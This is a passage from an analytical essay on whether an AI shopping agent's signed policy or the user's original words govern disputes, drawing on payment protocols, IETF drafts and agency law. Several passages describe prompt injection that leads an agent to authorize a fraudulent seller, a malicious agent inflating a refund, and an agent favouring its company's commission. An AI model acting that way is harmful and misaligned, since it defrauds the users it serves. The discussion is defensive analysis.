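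Verifiable Intent is close to AP2 v0.2, and Mastercard designed the two to work together. In Verifiable Intent the user's device key signs Layer 2 in both modes, while AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key after the user has agreed. This difference could matter in a dispute, because a signature from the user's device is better evidence against a provider that has misreported an approval. The device signature does not show whether the constraints were a good translation of the user's instruction.

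Mastercard's example of an autonomous request is "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Software can easily enforce the price limit and the choice of shop by checking the amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase. The specification calls such constraints *machine-enforceable*. Product name, brand, color and size are *descriptive fields*, which only give context.

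Suppose the user had also asked for a blue racket. If the agent records the color only in a descriptive field, the software won't enforce it and would still pay for a red racket at $280 from the right shop. The specification allows a list of permitted items, so the agent could prevent this by listing only blue rackets.

A descriptive field is still useful after an order is placed, because a person who compares the record with the order will see blue in one and red in the other. AP2 v0.2 can record that detail only in an item's title or identifier, and an auditor reading a bare list of identifiers can't tell whether the user wanted that color or it was just the one in stock.

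The fields describe a product, though, and requests often don't fit them. "Some balls" gives no quantity. A user might add that the racket is for a ten-year-old who has never played, which would rule out most rackets in the shop without naming a brand or a color. The published overview has no field for the request itself. Fourez also describes the agent as interpreting the consumer's instructions before it acts, so a model has already interpreted the "specific instructions" in the record.

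Outside developers have started to propose additions. One draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, describes the existing constraints as purely transactional and would add a family of constraints about the environment in which an agent acts. This would add conditions to the policy for software to verify before a purchase goes ahead, but it wouldn't preserve any more of what the user said.

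### Drafts that deal with the words directly

The IETF has also received proposals that do address the user's own words. These are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless renewed. They carry no IETF endorsement. They show what engineers have considered, but a company can ignore them without violating a standard.

The *Agent Operation Authorization* draft is the most relevant because it originally preserved the user's instruction but later removed it from the request. Revision 00, from November 2025, carried the instruction as a signed credential, so a service that received an agent's request would also receive a signed record of what the user had asked for. Revisions 01 and 02, from 2026, allow an optional hash or identifier in place of the instruction.

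This is a large change for audits. Suppose an agent asks an airline to cancel a booking when the user only asked what cancelling would cost. Under revision 00, the airline could find the discrepancy in its own files because it would receive the user's question along with the cancellation request. Under the later revisions, it would have to get the conversation from someone else, most likely the agent's provider.

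With the hash, the airline can confirm that the conversation text it obtains is the text behind the original request, but it cannot recover the conversation if everyone has deleted it. The identifier only shows which conversation to look for, so the airline has to trust whoever stored it, unless that record has its own protection. Both are optional, so a request that follows the draft may contain neither.

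The later design keeps private text away from services that may not need it, but it also makes the evidence depend on someone else's decision to keep a file.

The February 2026 draft *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for recording an agent's session, including the messages exchanged, in a form that others can verify. Such a record could preserve the ticket request and the correction that came ten minutes later, which no mandate would show. It would be evidence of what was said but would not authorize a payment, so someone would still have to link it to the right mandate, and AP2 v0.2 defines no standard field for that link. The draft's first revision was due to expire on 29 August 2026.

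### Who holds each record

AP2 v0.2 lists the parties that may be able to produce each mandate in a dispute. These are the shopping agent and the merchant for the Checkout Mandate, and the shopping agent, the wallet provider, the card network and the merchant's payment processor for the Payment Mandate. AP2 leaves retention periods and retrieval out of scope, although it notes that an automatic way to fetch the Checkout Mandate would be very useful.

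The agent's provider runs the conversation, and the agent stores the complete mandates, so the provider may be the only party with both the user's original words and the full policy. The provider's model also compiled those words into the policy. A user who complains that the policy misstates the instruction may therefore depend on the provider for proof, unless the user has kept a copy of the chat.

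The table compares the three payment formats for a purchase made while the user is away. "Provider" means the agent's provider.

| Record | AP2 v0.1 | AP2 v0.2 | Mastercard's Verifiable Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim words | No dedicated field, though the playback may happen to repeat them. Held by the user and the provider, if they keep the chat | No field. Held by the user and the provider, if they keep the chat | No field in the published overview. Held by the user and the provider, if they keep the chat |
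| Playback | In the Intent Mandate. Held by the agent and the merchant | Required in the conversation, with no field in the mandates. Held by the user and the provider, if they keep the chat | No field in the published overview, although descriptive fields may preserve some product details |
| Policy | A few fields in the Intent Mandate, such as product codes and expiry. Held by the agent and the merchant | Constraints in the open mandates. The agent holds all of them; the merchant and the payment companies see the parts they check | Constraints in Layer 2. The agent receives them; the merchant and the network see the parts relevant to them |
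| Approval | The user's signature on the Intent Mandate. Held by the agent and the merchant | A signature on the open mandates by the user's key or the provider's. Held by the agent and the parties that verify it | A signature on Layer 2 by the user's device key. Held by the agent and the parties that verify it |

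## The case for letting the policy govern

After an agent's purchase goes wrong, a seller or payment company can usually produce part of a signed policy, but not the conversation that led to it. One solution is to require someone to keep the conversation and produce it. Another is to let the policy govern, so that any action it permits counts as authorized, whatever the user typed beforehand.

The argument for this starts from how people and programs read the two records. Any program that tests a cart against "at most $1,000, including fees" gives the same result, whoever runs it and however long after the sale. Two people who consider whether row 15 is "close to the stage" may well disagree. (Programs agree only if they share a definition of each line, and AP2's muddle over dollars and cents is a reminder that this takes some care.)

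The wallet provider and the seller also relied on the policy. The wallet provider released a payment token and the seller handed over tickets because the purchase satisfied limits they could check. If an adjudicator then decides the case on the user's original instruction, which neither of them received, they bear a risk they could not check. The user is better placed to bear that risk, having written the instruction and approved the limits.

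Approval is the third step. The user had a chance to read the limits and refuse them, and courts often enforce terms that people signed without reading. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held a café owner to the small print of an order form for a cigarette machine because she had signed it.

Finally, people reinterpret what they said once they know how things turned out. If the back-row tickets double in resale value before the concert, the user probably won't mention the stage. If a friend offers two seats in row 3 instead, the same user may remember the stage as a firm condition. A user who can rely on the original instruction has something like a free option to keep the purchases that turn out well and return the others. Letting the policy govern removes that option because its limits were fixed before the sale.

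This is a good argument for a seller to make. It is much weaker for the agent's provider, which can't say that it never saw the words. The provider ran the conversation, and its model wrote the policy.

### From a prompt to an approved mission

McGuinness (2026) works out a detailed technical version of this position in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, an individual IETF draft. OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind the screens where you approve an app's access to your calendar. An *authorization server* issues the app a token that gives it access to the account. Tokens are usually short-lived and carry no record of the task they serve. McGuinness proposes adding a lasting record of the approved task, called a *Mission*, that every token would refer to.

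The record is built in stages. The agent first turns the user's prompt into a proposal called a *Mission Intent*, which contains a goal in ordinary language, the services the task needs, an expiry time and usually some constraints. McGuinness leaves open how the agent does this. *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* (2026), an earlier, longer account of the same design, calls the component that does it a *Mission Shaper* and allows it to be a language model, a form or a set of rules.

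The authorization server then derives an *Authority Set*, the exact operations the agent may carry out on each service, with their limits. It shows these to the person approving the task and, if that person agrees, records the Mission with one hash of the intent and one of the authority.

In McGuinness's example, the goal is "Reconcile Q3 invoices and post adjustments under $500." The derived authority lets the agent read invoices issued from July to September and write journal entries of up to $500 each. Services then enforce the derived authority and ignore the goal. *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* states that "Mission Intent is not authority" and treats the approved Mission, not the prompt, as the lasting governance record. *The Mission Model*, from the same website, describes the prompt as "Free-form, untrusted, ambiguous".

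McGuinness accepts that two authorization servers may derive different authority from the same intent, because each applies its own local rules, but whatever authority they derive has to mean the same thing everywhere. The draft therefore attaches a currency to every amount, treats "500" and "500.00" as equal, and has a service refuse a request if it can't enforce one of the limits. This supports the first step of the argument, because the policy has a single agreed reading even though the goal could have been translated into a different policy.

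The same example also shows what the user gives up. One of the intent's two success criteria is that every adjustment must reference a source invoice. The person approving sees this criterion and the hash covers it, but the draft forbids the server from using it to grant or limit authority. An agent that posts a $300 adjustment with no source invoice has therefore stayed within its authority. So has an agent that posts forty adjustments of $499, because the draft defines no cumulative budget.

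Corrections have to go through the same process. Authority under a Mission can't widen after approval, so a user whose sister decides to come along has to approve a new Mission for three tickets. Revoking a Mission stops the agent from getting further tokens, but if the user only types "don't buy them after all" into the chat, the agent stays authorized until someone passes the message to the server, which would surprise the user.

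*AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for a different protocol. The agent proposes a mission, a "Mission Authority" approves and enriches it, and every later authorization is evaluated against the approved mission.

AP2 adopts the principle "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". It holds that a payment should rest on firm proof of what each party intended, because a language model's output is too ambiguous to rely on. But when the user is absent, a model still infers the limits before anyone signs.

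In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of agents in digital and physical settings, Zhu and Cai (2026) make the general case that authority must exist outside natural language. Their example is the instruction "Handle my travel", which doesn't specify a spending limit, the acceptable airports, whether the agent may buy a non-refundable fare, or who may see the traveller's identity documents. Someone has to decide these points before software can enforce them.

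That argument is convincing about enforcement, but it doesn't show that the fixed version should also decide a dispute, and Zhu and Cai don't claim that it does. They say that even after every technical control has worked, it is still an open question whether a valid call satisfied what the user wanted.

### A model that writes its own permission

Letting the policy govern assumes that the policy is independent of the agent it restrains, but Surapani and colleagues point out that it may not be. If the model that will act also translates the request into limits, it writes its own authorization, and anyone who can manipulate the model can use the authorization process to obtain wider authority.

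Suppose the user asks the agent to look at a few ticket sites before setting the limits, and one page contains hidden text telling the agent to add a fraudulent reseller to the list of permitted sellers. If the user misses the extra name, the monitor will let the reseller's cart through, every later check will pass, and the log will contain a signed policy that permits the fraud. An adjudicator who treats that policy as conclusive lets the attacker benefit from a document the attacker helped write.

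The problem can arise without an attack on the system. Surapani and colleagues give a worked example in which a user asks an agent to "book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday". The delegated scope contains the destination, the date, the purpose and a maximum of $1,500, which the user never mentioned, but it omits "cheapest". The agent in the example finds a fare of $847, but a $1,400 fare would also have been within the scope.

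McGuinness's draft answers part of this by separating intent from authority. The agent's side writes the intent, and the authorization server must treat it as untrusted and limit the authority by its own rules. If the agent proposes exact permissions, the server may only narrow them, and the same proposal under the same version of the rules must always produce the same authority, so an auditor can rerun that step. McGuinness also lets a server generate authority from free text, optionally with a model's help, but calls this the "most semantically fraught option" and asks such servers to disclose that their results may vary.

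The separation protects against requests that this kind of agent should never make, but it does little about plausible requests that are wrong. In *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile*, the server doesn't interpret the prompt, so it can't detect that "cheapest" was dropped before the request arrived, and a $1,500 ceiling for a flight to Tokyo looks normal.

Surapani and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the circularity. The system can propose limits in readable form for the user to narrow or reject. It can offer pre-approved templates for common tasks. Or researchers can develop a formal semantics with provable properties for ordinary-language requests. They say that nobody has yet formalized any of these with guarantees. Payment formats already use the first approach, which relies almost entirely on the user's approval.

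### What the user's approval proves

Under McGuinness's draft, the person approving must see the derived authority itself, because "nothing commits that the derived authority faithfully reflects the goal". A screen that shows only the goal doesn't conform. Text from the agent has to look different from the authority the server derived, so that a cleverly worded goal can't pass as a permission. The server should also make clear which limits are actually enforced. If the authority changes while the user is reading, the server needs fresh consent.

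These rules are sensible, and a user who approved "at most $1,000, including fees" on such a screen has little ground to complain that fees counted. But a user can agree to five limits without agreeing that they are the only ones, so the approval doesn't settle whether the agent also had to follow the user's wish to sit near the stage.

Courts have made a related distinction between agreeing and merely clicking. In *Specht v Netscape* (2002), a US appeals court declined to hold people to licence terms that they could have seen only by scrolling past the download button. The court treated their click only as a request for the software.

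It can also be unclear what the user agreed to when the screen shows two texts. Imagine a playback that promises seats "as near the stage as I can get", with the five limits listed underneath. On McGuinness's account the user consents to the limits, but most people would read the sentence and skim the list. In the English case *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning* (1951), a dry cleaner could not rely on a signed exclusion of all liability because its assistant had told the customer that it covered only certain kinds of damage, such as damage to beads and sequins. A provider whose agent displayed the misleading sentence looks rather like the dry cleaner, but the seller doesn't, because it never spoke to the user.

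Cryptography is of limited help here. Surapani and colleagues argue that it is possible to prove that a certain key signed something but not that a person understood and intended the particular result, and that more cryptography won't close this gap. McGuinness's hash of the authority shows what the user approved but not how the screen presented it. The earlier profile also hashes a record of the disclosure, including its language and template version, while the newer draft leaves that to an optional companion document. Even with that record, *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* warns, the hashes don't prove that the screen displayed the authority faithfully or that the user understood it.

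Showing people more may not help them catch errors. Zhu and Cai note that someone who approves a general plan can't catch an error in its details, while someone who sees every call may miss the important one among hundreds.

### The DAO: code above its description

People have already tried making the exact text govern. In 2016 the German start-up Slock.it wrote the code for The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger. Buyers put in about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $150 million. Under the terms on the fund's website, the program prevailed over any description that conflicted with it: "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation." Any explanation in ordinary language was for educational purposes only.

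On 17 June 2016 an attacker withdrew about 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million. The code allowed investors to leave with their share of the fund, but it paid them before it reduced their balance to zero. The attacker used a program that responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal. Ethereum's computers executed the code exactly as written, and since the balance was still there, the fund paid again many times.

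An open letter soon appeared, supposedly from the attacker, although its digital signature was invalid. The letter described the extra ether as a reward that the code offered for leaving, and cited the fund's own terms as support. If the code did set out all the terms, that argument is hard to rebut.

The community rejected it anyway. The code held the ether for about four weeks before the attacker could spend it, and on 20 July most Ethereum participants switched to modified software that moved the ether to a new program, from which investors could reclaim it. Some participants objected that this betrayed the whole idea and carried on with the unmodified ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the proceeds.

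The clause didn't constrain regulators either. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in 2017 that the fund's tokens were securities, it considered what Slock.it and its founders had told buyers outside the code.

The DAO weakens the case for treating a policy as conclusive. Its investors had a clear clause, public code and several weeks to inspect it, yet once the loss was large enough, most of those who had accepted the clause were unwilling to be bound by it. A user approving a shopping policy has perhaps ten seconds to inspect it.

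Still, no court ruled on the clause, and the attacker had studied the code, found the mistake and built a program to exploit it. A shop that sells two valid tickets to an agent has done none of that. The episode supports an exception for people who knowingly exploit a faulty policy, but it is less relevant to a seller who relied on the policy in good faith.

### Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts

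The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with a less blatant case in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine disabled a program that normally kept the exchange supplied with orders, leaving few offers. Quoine's system then flagged two customers who traded on credit as having too little collateral and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

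B2C2's offer was the best available. Its programmer had set a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the software lacked enough market data. The trades went through at roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin, and B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its own terms described completed orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

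One of Quoine's defences was *unilateral mistake*. In Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was fundamentally mistaken about a term and the other side actually knew it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side only ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. Quoine argued that the two customers would never knowingly have paid such prices. But programs made the trades on both sides, and no person at B2C2 knew about them at the time, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

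The majority looked to the programmer's knowledge. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output, so it could do only what he had programmed it to do. The majority therefore asked whether, at any time between writing the program and the trades, he had believed that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price of 10 bitcoin, and had set it to profit from that mistake. They accepted that he hadn't. They also considered that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract but lost a separate claim that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust.

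One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. He would have asked how an honest and reasonable trader would have reacted on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and Lord Mance thought the law should allow the reversal.

The result supports letting the exact record govern, since the court held the exchange to the trades the programs had made at an absurd price. The reasoning supports it less strongly, because both the majority and the dissent looked outside the code, at what a person knew or would have realized. If a shopping agent turned a $1,000 budget into a $10,000 limit and bought two seats for $9,000, a seller who charged everyone $9,000 would have a strong case under the majority's test, but a seller who had programmed that price to catch agents with mistyped limits would not.

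The reasoning also fits the software that checks a cart against the policy much better than the language model that writes the policy, because only the checking software is reliably deterministic, as B2C2's was. Five runs of one pipeline on the same airline rules produced policies that behaved differently, and no programmer had chosen any of the differences. The trial judge in *Quoine* limited his ruling to deterministic programs and left open how to treat software that could be said to have a mind of its own. A court considering a model-compiled policy would therefore have to decide afresh whether to look at the provider's knowledge, the user's, or what either would have thought on reading the policy.

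### Reading an unclear policy against its drafter

A defender of the policy can concede that users rarely study what they approve and still let the policy govern, by reading any unclear line against the party whose software drafted it. Contract lawyers call this rule *contra proferentem*. Under the EU consumer law version, when a written term that a business puts to a consumer is unclear, the reading most favourable to the consumer prevails. For agents, the rule would make the provider bear the consequences of vague drafting, and the provider is the only party able to improve the model.

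Letting the policy govern would settle some disputes. If the policy records only the name of the tour, and the agent buys tickets for September instead of July, the user could insist on the July reading in a dispute with the provider.

Most of the errors that researchers have measured don't involve ambiguity, though. The rule applies only when a line has two possible meanings, and "exactly 2" has one. Leaving out the stage didn't make the other five lines unclear. Compiled policies are precise by design, and the rule can't correct a precise policy, even one that omits half the request.

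In *Lamps Plus v Varela* (2019), the US Supreme Court described the rule that ambiguous terms are read against their drafter as a last resort, for use only when the ordinary methods of interpretation leave doubt. Those methods can include looking at what the parties said to each other. An adjudicator who follows that order may ask for the conversation before reaching the rule, and the policy would then no longer decide the case alone.

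In a dispute between the user and the seller, the rule may even work against the user. The user's agent drafted the mandate, so the seller could argue that any doubt should count against the user. The consumer version of the rule is not much help, because it covers terms that a business offers to a consumer, and a mandate that a consumer's agent sends to a shop hardly fits that description.

Reading the policy against its drafter therefore works best between the user and the provider. In the ticket case, the seller keeps the $640, and the user takes the complaint about the back row to the company whose model left the instruction about the stage out of the policy. No reading of the other five lines will supply the missing one unless a court is willing to correct a document that misstates an agreement.

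## The case for letting the user's words govern

The opposite position is that the permission is in the user's words, and the policy is useful evidence of what the user permitted. If the language model misread the request for concert tickets, the user never gave the permission that the policy's five lines describe. *Intent Security* (2026), an individual IETF draft, uses the term "derived directive" for a text like the policy.

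Letting the user's words govern would not have to mean that users could return anything they regret buying. The law on human agents rests on the same idea, and it doesn't let people undo a purchase just because they regret it.

### What an agent may reasonably take the user to want

The standard summary of the US rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts don't have to follow the institute's summaries, but they often do.

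*Actual authority* is the authority an agent gets from what the principal communicates to it. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, covers actions that the principal's statements or conduct designate or imply, plus acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The agent's authority depends on what it reasonably understands when it decides how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, it must use that meaning. Otherwise, it must read the phrase as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duty of loyalty to the principal.

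*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a manager who, at 3 p.m., hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over others at $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to choose it, because the manager stressed the urgency and gave no directions on how to send the document. A manager who would have preferred the $75 service still has to pay. They add that a principal who grants wide discretion may regret it later but can't disown reasonable acts.

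The test is what the agent could reasonably have understood when it acted, so a change in the tickets' resale value a month later makes no difference. This answers much of the worry that users will reinterpret their requests once they know the outcome.

Suppose a friend had agreed to buy the concert tickets. On the morning of the sale, the friend sees two seats in row 5 for $900 and two in the back row for $640. No reasonable friend would think the user wanted the back row, so the friend has no authority to buy those seats. If only the back row is left, those seats are as close to the stage as possible, and the friend may buy them. If the user had instead said "make sure we're close to the main stage", the friend should probably call before buying anything at the back. The five-line policy would allow the back-row purchase in all three cases.

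The test also handles some of the other divergences. After the message about the sister, the friend has authority to buy three tickets, because authority depends on the friend's understanding at the time of purchase. The friend could also buy returned seats a week after the sale closes, since the user never set an end date. Booking fees are incidental to buying tickets, like the petrol in Open Casebook's example of an agent who drives a package across the country. But a friend who paid $1,050 in total would have a weak case, since the policy's reading of the budget is probably fair.

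Terms of sale are easy to overlook. In another of Open Casebook's examples, an agent has authority to buy some first-edition gaming books. The seller is the buyer's enemy from school and adds a clause requiring arbitration of the buyer's claims about the old bullying. The agent has authority to buy the books but not to sign a contract with that clause. The ticket policy doesn't mention terms of sale, so it would allow a checkout with a similar clause.

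The duty of loyalty also supports letting the user's words govern. Desai and Riedl imagine a user who tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent pays $350, although another vendor sells the identical model for $300, because the agent's company earns a commission on the more expensive sale. A policy with a $450 limit would allow this, but a human agent who did the same would breach the duty of loyalty.

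### Software is not a legal agent

All of this law concerns people. Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so. A program can't agree to anything. Powell writes, in a law review article on legal personhood for software, that the Restatement treats computer programs as "mere instrumentalities" of the person using them.

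Desai and Riedl call it a mistake to equate software agents with human ones, partly because of consent. They also argue that the law keeps human agents in line by threatening them with lost pay and lawsuits, and that software doesn't respond to those threats as people do. They therefore treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and look to engineering for most of the solutions. Kolt (2026) also uses agency law to identify problems, such as agents that know more than their principals. He doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems so fast and hard to interpret.

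Courts have been cautious. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose assistant shops on Amazon's site for Perplexity's users, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorized access to computers. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an order that had blocked the assistant. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judges said they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, for example in tort. The court left the ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

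A German case supports the same conclusion. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for what its website's chatbot told consumers and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party.

These rulings are a problem for the view that the user's words should govern. If the agent is only a tool, then its purchase looks like the user's own, even when the agent gets the order wrong. Someone who types 20 instead of 2 on an order form can't argue that the keyboard acted without authority. But neither court was dealing with a mistranslated request, and the Ninth Circuit was interpreting one word in one kind of statute.

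An adjudicator can use the question behind section 2.02 without applying the doctrine itself. The adjudicator would ask what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood, which doesn't require assuming that the software understood anything. A card network or an agent's provider could write that question into its rules as the standard for authorization.

They could also write in the opposite standard. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article about customer-service chatbots, treats the protocols and scripts given to a bot as its actual authority. Applied to shopping, that standard would make the policy the source of authority and exclude the conversation. That seems reasonable for a business that chose the scripts itself, but the ticket buyer chose only the request, and the provider's model wrote the policy.

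### Asking a court to correct the policy

Even if the policy counts as the user's own document, courts can correct a document that misstates what people agreed. The judge changes the wording to match the agreement and enforces the corrected version, a remedy called *reformation* in the US and *rectification* in England. In *Hoffman v Chapman* (1943), a couple bought part of a lot in Maryland, but the deed mistakenly transferred all of it. The state's highest court corrected the deed to cover only the part they had agreed to buy.

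The usual US statement of the elements of reformation is section 155 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which requires an agreement, a writing that fails to express it, and a mistake by both parties about what the writing contains or does. A court may also reform a document when one side was mistaken because the other lied about its contents. The party seeking reformation needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil test of more likely than not. Failing to read the document carefully doesn't normally rule out reformation, so a user who hurriedly approved a screen with a fingerprint could still seek it. But a court won't reform a document to the extent that this would unfairly affect third parties, such as good-faith buyers.

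An English court can correct a document for a shared mistake only if the parties had the same intention when they signed, had shown it to each other, and by mistake signed a document that doesn't reflect it. In *FSHC v GLAS Trust* (2019), a company meant to give its lenders one piece of security that was missing from an earlier deal. The deeds it signed also imposed extra obligations that neither side intended, and the Court of Appeal upheld an order removing them. The court held that the parties must actually have shared the intention, unless they had already made a binding contract, in which case the contract's objective meaning counts. The ordinary civil standard of proof applies, but judges expect convincing evidence because a signed document is strong evidence of what the signers meant. If only one side was mistaken, the court may still correct the document when the other side knew of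 the mistake, kept quiet and stood to benefit.

The ticket buyer would struggle to meet either test against the seller. The seller never saw the request, so the mandate couldn't have misstated any earlier understanding between them about the stage. The seller made no mistake and didn't know the user had made one. Its position would be weaker if it had received a playback promising seats "as near the stage as I can get", because it would at least have read the agent's account of what the user wanted.

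The user has better evidence in a claim against the provider, but the claim is legally odd. The provider's systems received the words, so the user did express the intention to the provider. But a court would have to find that the provider shared that intention, and probably no employee ever read the request. The policy is also closer to a set of instructions from the user, drafted by the provider's software, than to an agreement between the two.

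English law on wills offers a closer comparison. Under section 20 of the Administration of Justice Act 1982, a court can rectify a will that fails to carry out the testator's intentions because of a clerical error or "a failure to understand his instructions". Drafting a will closely resembles compilation because a solicitor turns ordinary speech into exact text, usually only one party's intention matters, and the solicitor's notes may show what the client asked for. California's Supreme Court similarly held in 2015 that courts could reform even an unambiguous will on clear and convincing evidence.

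The comparison with wills is weaker when someone has paid for what the document gives them. A beneficiary who loses a mistaken gift is no worse off, but a seller who hands over tickets and then loses the $640 is worse off. A court that borrowed the rule for wills would therefore have good reason to apply it only to disputes between the user and the provider.

The chat log would be unusually good evidence in such a case. People who seek reformation often rely on memories of a conversation, while an agent's user may have the exact words, timestamped. Those words would be enough to correct a $10,000 limit to $1,000, or September to July. To add the missing line about the stage, a court would also have to decide what it should say. A judge could accept "as close as possible within the budget", even though no seller's software could have applied it.

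### Statutes and their coded versions

Governments face the same question when they turn laws into software, an approach known as *rules as code*. The OECD paper *Cracking the Code* (2020) describes the aim as an official machine-readable version of a law or regulation that exists alongside the natural-language one. That leaves open which version prevails if they differ. Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes argued in *Legislation as Code for New Zealand* (2021) that coding a statute means interpreting it, and that interpretation is ultimately for the courts.

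Australia got an official answer to a similar question after its "Robodebt" scheme went wrong. The scheme's program applied the law to people's benefits, though it wasn't a rules-as-code project, since nobody offered the program as a version of the law. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the program took a year's income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to have been overpaid while out of work.

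The government took Deanna Amato's tax refund to pay one of these debts, and she challenged the debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the court declared that the averaged figures could not establish that she owed the money. In 2021 a judge approving a settlement put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The software had applied its rule consistently to all of them, but that was no defence because the rule did not match the statute.

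This supports treating a coded rule as a reading of its source. It is less useful for deciding who should bear the loss when a third party has relied on that reading, because a seller can't check a mandate against a private chat the way anyone can check the program against a public statute.

### Checking the request before the agent acts

If the user's words are to govern, it would help to give them to the party that acts on them. *Intent Admission Assertions for Agentic Systems* (Jiang, 2026), an individual IETF draft that expires on 25 December 2026, proposes a way to do this. Slides by Jiang, Li and colleagues for a short talk at the IETF's 126th meeting, *Who Approved This Request?*, use a refund to illustrate the problem.

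A user tells an agent, "Refund order #123, up to $50." A malicious agent replaces this with a request to refund at least $5,000 on order #125. It presents a valid access token that allows payments in general, and the shop's system pays out $5,000. The system had checked the caller's identity and token, but nothing it received showed what the user had approved.

The draft adds an *admission point* where the request enters the system. It verifies who originated the request, checks whether they may ask for such an action, and obtains the user's consent if its rules require it. If these steps succeed, it signs a short statement called an *Intent Admission Assertion*. The statement contains a hash of the request, the permitted action, limits such as a maximum amount, the system it is meant for, the party allowed to present it, and an expiry time. In the draft's example, it lasts two minutes. The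 agent carries the statement but doesn't sign it.

Before paying, the shop's system recomputes the hash from the request it received and checks the action against the limits. The altered request gives a different hash, and $5,000 is over the $50 limit, so the system refuses. As Jiang and colleagues present it, the request is sent with the statement, so the shop could read "up to $50" for itself, which a seller under AP2 v0.2 can't do.

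The draft protects the user's words only if those words themselves reach the admission point. Jiang defines the originator of a request as whatever produces it, which may be an application or an agent. In the draft's example, it is an agent. Suppose the user types "Refund the customer whose mug arrived broken, up to $50", and the agent looks up the wrong customer and submits "Refund order #125, $50". The hash will match the agent's version. If the user confirms the refund without recognizing the order number, the user will have consented to it and every check will pass.

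The ticket request has the same difficulty. If the agent submits the five lines, the admission point will hash a request that no longer mentions the stage. The short lifetime also doesn't suit a user who gives an instruction on Monday for a sale on Friday. The agent would have to submit the request on Friday and rely on Monday's consent, which the draft allows as a "prior grant". To preserve the user's words, the system would have to record them on Monday, before compilation.

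### Vague words, injected text and the absent merchant

Vagueness is less of a problem than it seems, because an adjudicator who applies the section 2.02 test only has to decide whether the agent's reading of "close to the stage" was reasonable, and a vague phrase has several reasonable readings. Even an adjudicator who would have bought seats no farther back than row 12 would probably accept an agent's purchase in row 15. Adjudicators' decisions will still vary more than a program's would, and somebody has to read the conversation, which is hard to justify for a $30 purchase.

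Context is more of a problem because the test includes circumstances the agent has notice of, and a software agent may have access to years of the user's email. An unhappy user could search that email for an old complaint about sitting at the back. A sensible rule might count only what the agent retrieved for the task, but that would require a record of what it retrieved.

Injected text is a reason to let the user's words govern, at least in principle. Actual authority comes only from what the principal communicates, so a line hidden in a web page confers none, even if it ends up in a policy that the user signs. An adjudicator would need to know which parts of the conversation the user wrote, and a log that runs messages and web pages together wouldn't show that. Yakung (2026), in *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, proposes hashing the human's instruction at the start and passing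 the hash unchanged to every agent that takes on part of the task, so that a later rewrite wouldn't match. None of this helps if the user pastes in an email that contains hidden instructions, because the injected text is then part of the user's own message.

The merchant, however, can't comply with a chat it never saw. Agency law addresses this problem through *apparent authority*, which exists under section 2.03 of the Restatement when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) distinguishes this from actual authority, which depends on the agent's belief rather than the third party's.

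Desai and Riedl explain that the law protects the third party because principals could otherwise keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the rest, and nobody could safely deal with an agent. The English case *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893) illustrates a related rule. The owners of a beerhouse had forbidden their manager to buy cigars for the business on credit. He bought some anyway from a supplier who didn't know about the ban or the owners, and the court made the owners pay. Their private instruction governed what the manager was allowed to do, but it couldn't defeat the supplier's claim.

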